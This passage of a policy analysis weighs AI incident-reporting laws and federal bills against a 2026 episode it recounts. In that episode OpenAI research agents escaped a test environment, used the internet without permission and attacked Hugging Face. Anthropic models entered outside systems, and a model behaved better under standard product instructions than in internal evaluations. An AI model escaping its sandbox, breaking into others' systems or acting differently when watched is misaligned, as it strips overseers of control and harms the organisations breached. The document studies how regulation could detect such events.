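Carnegie's November 2026 report on SB 53, by Ziosi and others, starts from what it calls an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers regulate AI early, they may entrench bad rules, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws while companies design their own safety practices. On this view, a notification duty can be worthwhile even if nobody can act on any single report.

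Scott Singer had a leading part in writing both the California and Carnegie reports, so they are not independent endorsements. Two contributors to the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dean Ball, have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. These companies prefer reporting duties to many of the alternatives, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Objections to each premise

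Developers sometimes don't know what their own models have done. Anthropic had to search old logs to find out that its models had entered three organisations' systems. This weakens the first premise but doesn't refute it, because Anthropic had the logs and no regulator did. It is also a good reason to add a duty for developers to look for incidents.

The events of 2026 cast some doubt on the second premise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents that SB 53 did not require them to report, so voluntary disclosure apparently did more than the legal duty. But OpenAI made its disclosure only after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and Anthropic only after OpenAI. As Kolt and colleagues point out, a developer may not want to expose its failures unless its competitors must do the same. A legal duty can remove that worry if its definition of an incident covers the events that matter.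 California's definition did not cover these incidents, but changing a definition is easier than overcoming a company's reluctance to disclose.

Kolt and colleagues themselves raise the main objections to the third premise. Companies may misreport, by accident or on purpose, and a duty to disclose test results may discourage rigorous tests. They suggest penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, auditors approved by regulators, and "safe harbours", which protect a company from liability arising from its reports.

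A safe harbour could easily protect developers too much. Suppose a model damages a hospital's records and its developer reports the incident. The law could stop the hospital from using the report as evidence but still let it sue over the damage. If the law barred the lawsuit altogether, the developer would have a strong reason to report but much less reason to prevent the next incident. Even the narrower protection could weaken the hospital's case, because the report may be the best evidence it could get.

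The warnings that EPA left unread and the ignition-switch report that road-safety officials misunderstood are evidence against the fourth premise. More readers would help, and Kolt and colleagues propose a scheme that would add them. Governments would receive everything, while independent experts and other developers would receive the parts about risks and safeguards. A developer would get this information only if it contributed its own.

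Some evidence suggests that sharing with competitors works. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had made an incident public. If OpenAI had instead sent a confidential report to Cal OES, and Cal OES had not passed on the lesson, Anthropic might never have looked.

The fifth premise is the weakest under current law, at least if "better decisions" means stopping something dangerous, because SB 53 gives officials no power to do that. The Carnegie report argues that the information will improve later laws. Legislators did act quickly after the summer's events, but they were responding to public disclosures. Confidential reports can't have the same effect unless somebody tells legislators what is in them.

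### Other objections to relying on notification

Some critics worry that a reporting law gives people a false sense of security. Voters may assume that somebody is watching, and legislators may feel that they have dealt with the problem. California is a partial counterexample so far, because the attack on Hugging Face exposed the gap in SB 53 and the Assembly held a hearing within three weeks. But Hugging Face had noticed the attack and announced it. If it had been less alert, the law might have reassured people without providing any information.

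Companies worry about cost and secrecy. Industry complained about the "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" in a discussion draft of the main House bill published in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The cost complaint is much stronger against audits and monitoring than against notices, which take little time to write. To address secrecy, Kolt and colleagues suggest that the version of an incident report shared with competitors should describe the dangerous behaviour but omit the model's design, training data and computing power.

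Supporters of audits or approval think reports alone will never be enough. They are right that a company's own account needs checking and that a notice cannot stop anything. But requiring approval before release would not necessarily have prevented the events of July. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack, so it would not have applied for approval. An approval rule that covered internal use might have caught it, but officials would still have needed good information from the company to decide.

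The last objection is that states should leave the subject to Congress. In a statement from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters said the House bill would provide uniform standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork. Different definitions and deadlines make compliance harder, but the differences so far are small because New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's. A single federal form that states could also receive would solve most of the problem. Stopping states from adding duties would do more harm than these differences do, since a state may notice a gap before Congress does.

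### What OpenAI asked California to add

On August 21, a month after it disclosed its role in the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not supported until the governor signed it. As The Next Web reports, it wanted three changes:

- The law should apply to frontier models during training and evaluation.
- Developers should have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past an outsider's security controls and compromise its confidential information.
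- Developers should have to protect their systems better throughout a model's development, so that the model cannot get around internal security controls.

The second change would fill a gap in SB 53, which does not require developers to look for incidents. Monitoring would raise the share of incidents that companies detect, even at companies that would not look for them voluntarily.

However, OpenAI's definition is narrow and might not cover a takeover of its own research cluster. The third change might make such a takeover less likely, but a security requirement does not oblige companies to notify the state when security fails. A duty to monitor does not oblige them to report what they find either, so California would also have to change its definition of a critical safety incident.

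The request may also help OpenAI commercially. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive he interviewed, thought competitors might find those costs harder to absorb. That is a reason to scale the security requirements to a developer's size, but not a good reason to exempt anyone from monitoring a model that can break into other companies' computers.

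OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session. The governor has also recommended widening the definition of a reportable incident, but the state has not yet done so.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same general design as SB 53. The Next Web describes the requirements in both as stronger than SB 53's. The clearest difference in New York is the 72-hour deadline. OpenAI has supported both measures.

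A shorter deadline makes no difference if the event is not reportable. If New York's officials read their law as Cal OES reads California's, a break-in that injured nobody would still produce no report. If they interpreted deception by a model more broadly, they would receive the report 12 days sooner than California would.

### The FRONTIER Act in the House

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department to receive reports, and it would remove several of the limits in SB 53:

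| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Always reportable |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Reportable if death or bodily injury results | Always reportable |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| Maximum fine for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
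| Compulsory outside checks | None | An annual audit for large developers, plus continuing assessment for the largest |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders |

The fine would grow with time, as it does for late merger filings, so a developer that missed the deadline by 30 days could owe up to $30 million.

The bill also improves the rule on timing. The deadline would begin once a developer knew enough to believe an incident had happened, so the developer could not delay reporting until it fully understood the incident. The bill still doesn't specify which employees' knowledge counts.

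Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use would work much as they do in California. The main addition is two forms of outside checking.

- Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. A developer is large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their safety measures were adequate.

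The audits apply only to laboratories that meet both tests, so one that spent billions but sold almost nothing would be exempt. It would still have to report incidents.

The verifiers would have far more freedom than METR had at OpenAI. A developer would have to give them access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed, and the verifiers would have to disclose any important limit on that access. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, they would have seven days to report it. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

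The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, information Anthropic says it did not get in June. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a quick hearing. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, although officials might still try to use export controls on other grounds.

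This power applies only when a risk is present or impending and as large as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than that, so an order in July would have depended on what officials thought the agents might do next.

The July bill has weaknesses as an information system. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. If developers keep getting more capability from less training, the threshold would need to be lowered. The essay's main complaint is that the bill does little to establish the agency that would run the system. Trahan's summary also lists no protection for whistleblowers.

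The most controversial part was the limit on state law. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the limit's targets. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and their attorneys general could have chosen to receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

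That limit has since gone. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has produced a revised FRONTIER Act and that neither it nor two other new federal proposals override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the original bill as pending in committee.

### Other federal proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of very large models to join an Energy Department testing programme before release and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and could be fined at least $1 million a day, but officials could not block a model because of its test results. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan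 moment on Capitol Hill* that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation.

The two newest proposals go further. Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing system, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed too dangerous, and officials could limit how fast a company's models improved and require human oversight of AI research. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

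The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, from June 2026, leaves the choice of models and developers to later regulations, based on capability or other thresholds. That would let officials respond to new techniques more easily than a fixed number of operations would, but nobody can yet say whom the duty would cover.

A separate group of senators discussed a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Those talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

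None of these federal proposals is law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so unless it acts within weeks, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### What each would have revealed in the summer of 2026

The table compares the proposals by what a regulator would have learned about the attack on Hugging Face, and when. It assumes that each law was already in force, that the models met any compute threshold, and that OpenAI complied. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on disputed or undefined wording.

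| Law or proposal | What the regulator would have learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as Cal OES reads it | Nothing from a required report* | Never |
| SB 53 with OpenAI's changes and a matching duty to report | Agents had entered an outsider's system* | July 24 if monitoring caught the first such intrusion on July 9; August 4 if OpenAI discovered it on July 20 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing on a narrow reading; on a broad one, that agents had deceived OpenAI* | July 23, counting from July 20 |
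| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably nothing, if officials read it as Cal OES reads SB 53* | No report on that reading |
| FRONTIER Act (July): incident report | OpenAI had lost control of its agents* | May 29 at the earliest, July 23 at the latest |
| FRONTIER Act (July): outside verifier | Whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and perhaps how they had failed | Within seven days if the verifier withdrew an earlier favourable finding; otherwise up to six months |
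| AI Risk Evaluation Act | How well GPT-5.6 Sol could attack computer systems, but probably little about the research model* | Before the limited release on June 26, if that counted as deployment |
| MONITOR Act | Much the same, with the power to refuse a licence* | Before June 26, if the limited release needed a licence |
| SAFE AI Act | Possibly the first escapes, from evaluators inside OpenAI* | Late May, if testing a model counted as internal use |
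| AI Incident Reporting Act | Impossible to say until officials write the regulations* | Unknown |

The model behaved much better with the standard ChatGPT software and instructions, so government testers who examined only the product customers would use could have missed, before release, the behaviour that appeared in OpenAI's own evaluations.

The wide range of dates for the FRONTIER Act comes from two uncertainties. The July text does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI could have had a reasonable belief that it had lost control at several points:

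| If OpenAI knew enough on | Federal report due | Position at that point |
|---|---|---|
| May 26, when an agent reached the internet | May 29 | About six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face |
| June 27, when a security tool raised an alert | June 30 | Eleven days before the attack |
| July 5, when OpenAI opened a security incident | July 8 | Three days before the attack |
| July 20, when it connected its agents to Hugging Face | July 23 | Two days after OpenAI's public disclosure |

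A plain reading of "loss of control" would include an agent that left its test environment and used the internet without permission. But a developer that could still switch the agent off could argue that it had not lost control. Congress could settle this by defining the term to include any unauthorised escape from a restricted environment.

Removing the injury condition and shortening the deadline work best together. If California had removed the condition but kept its 15-day deadline, a report would have been due on July 20, counting from July 5. That was a week after the attack ended. If the state had also shortened the deadline to 72 hours, the report would have been due on July 8. Officials would have had three days before OpenAI resumed testing to read it and ask whether the company had really cut its agents off from the internet.
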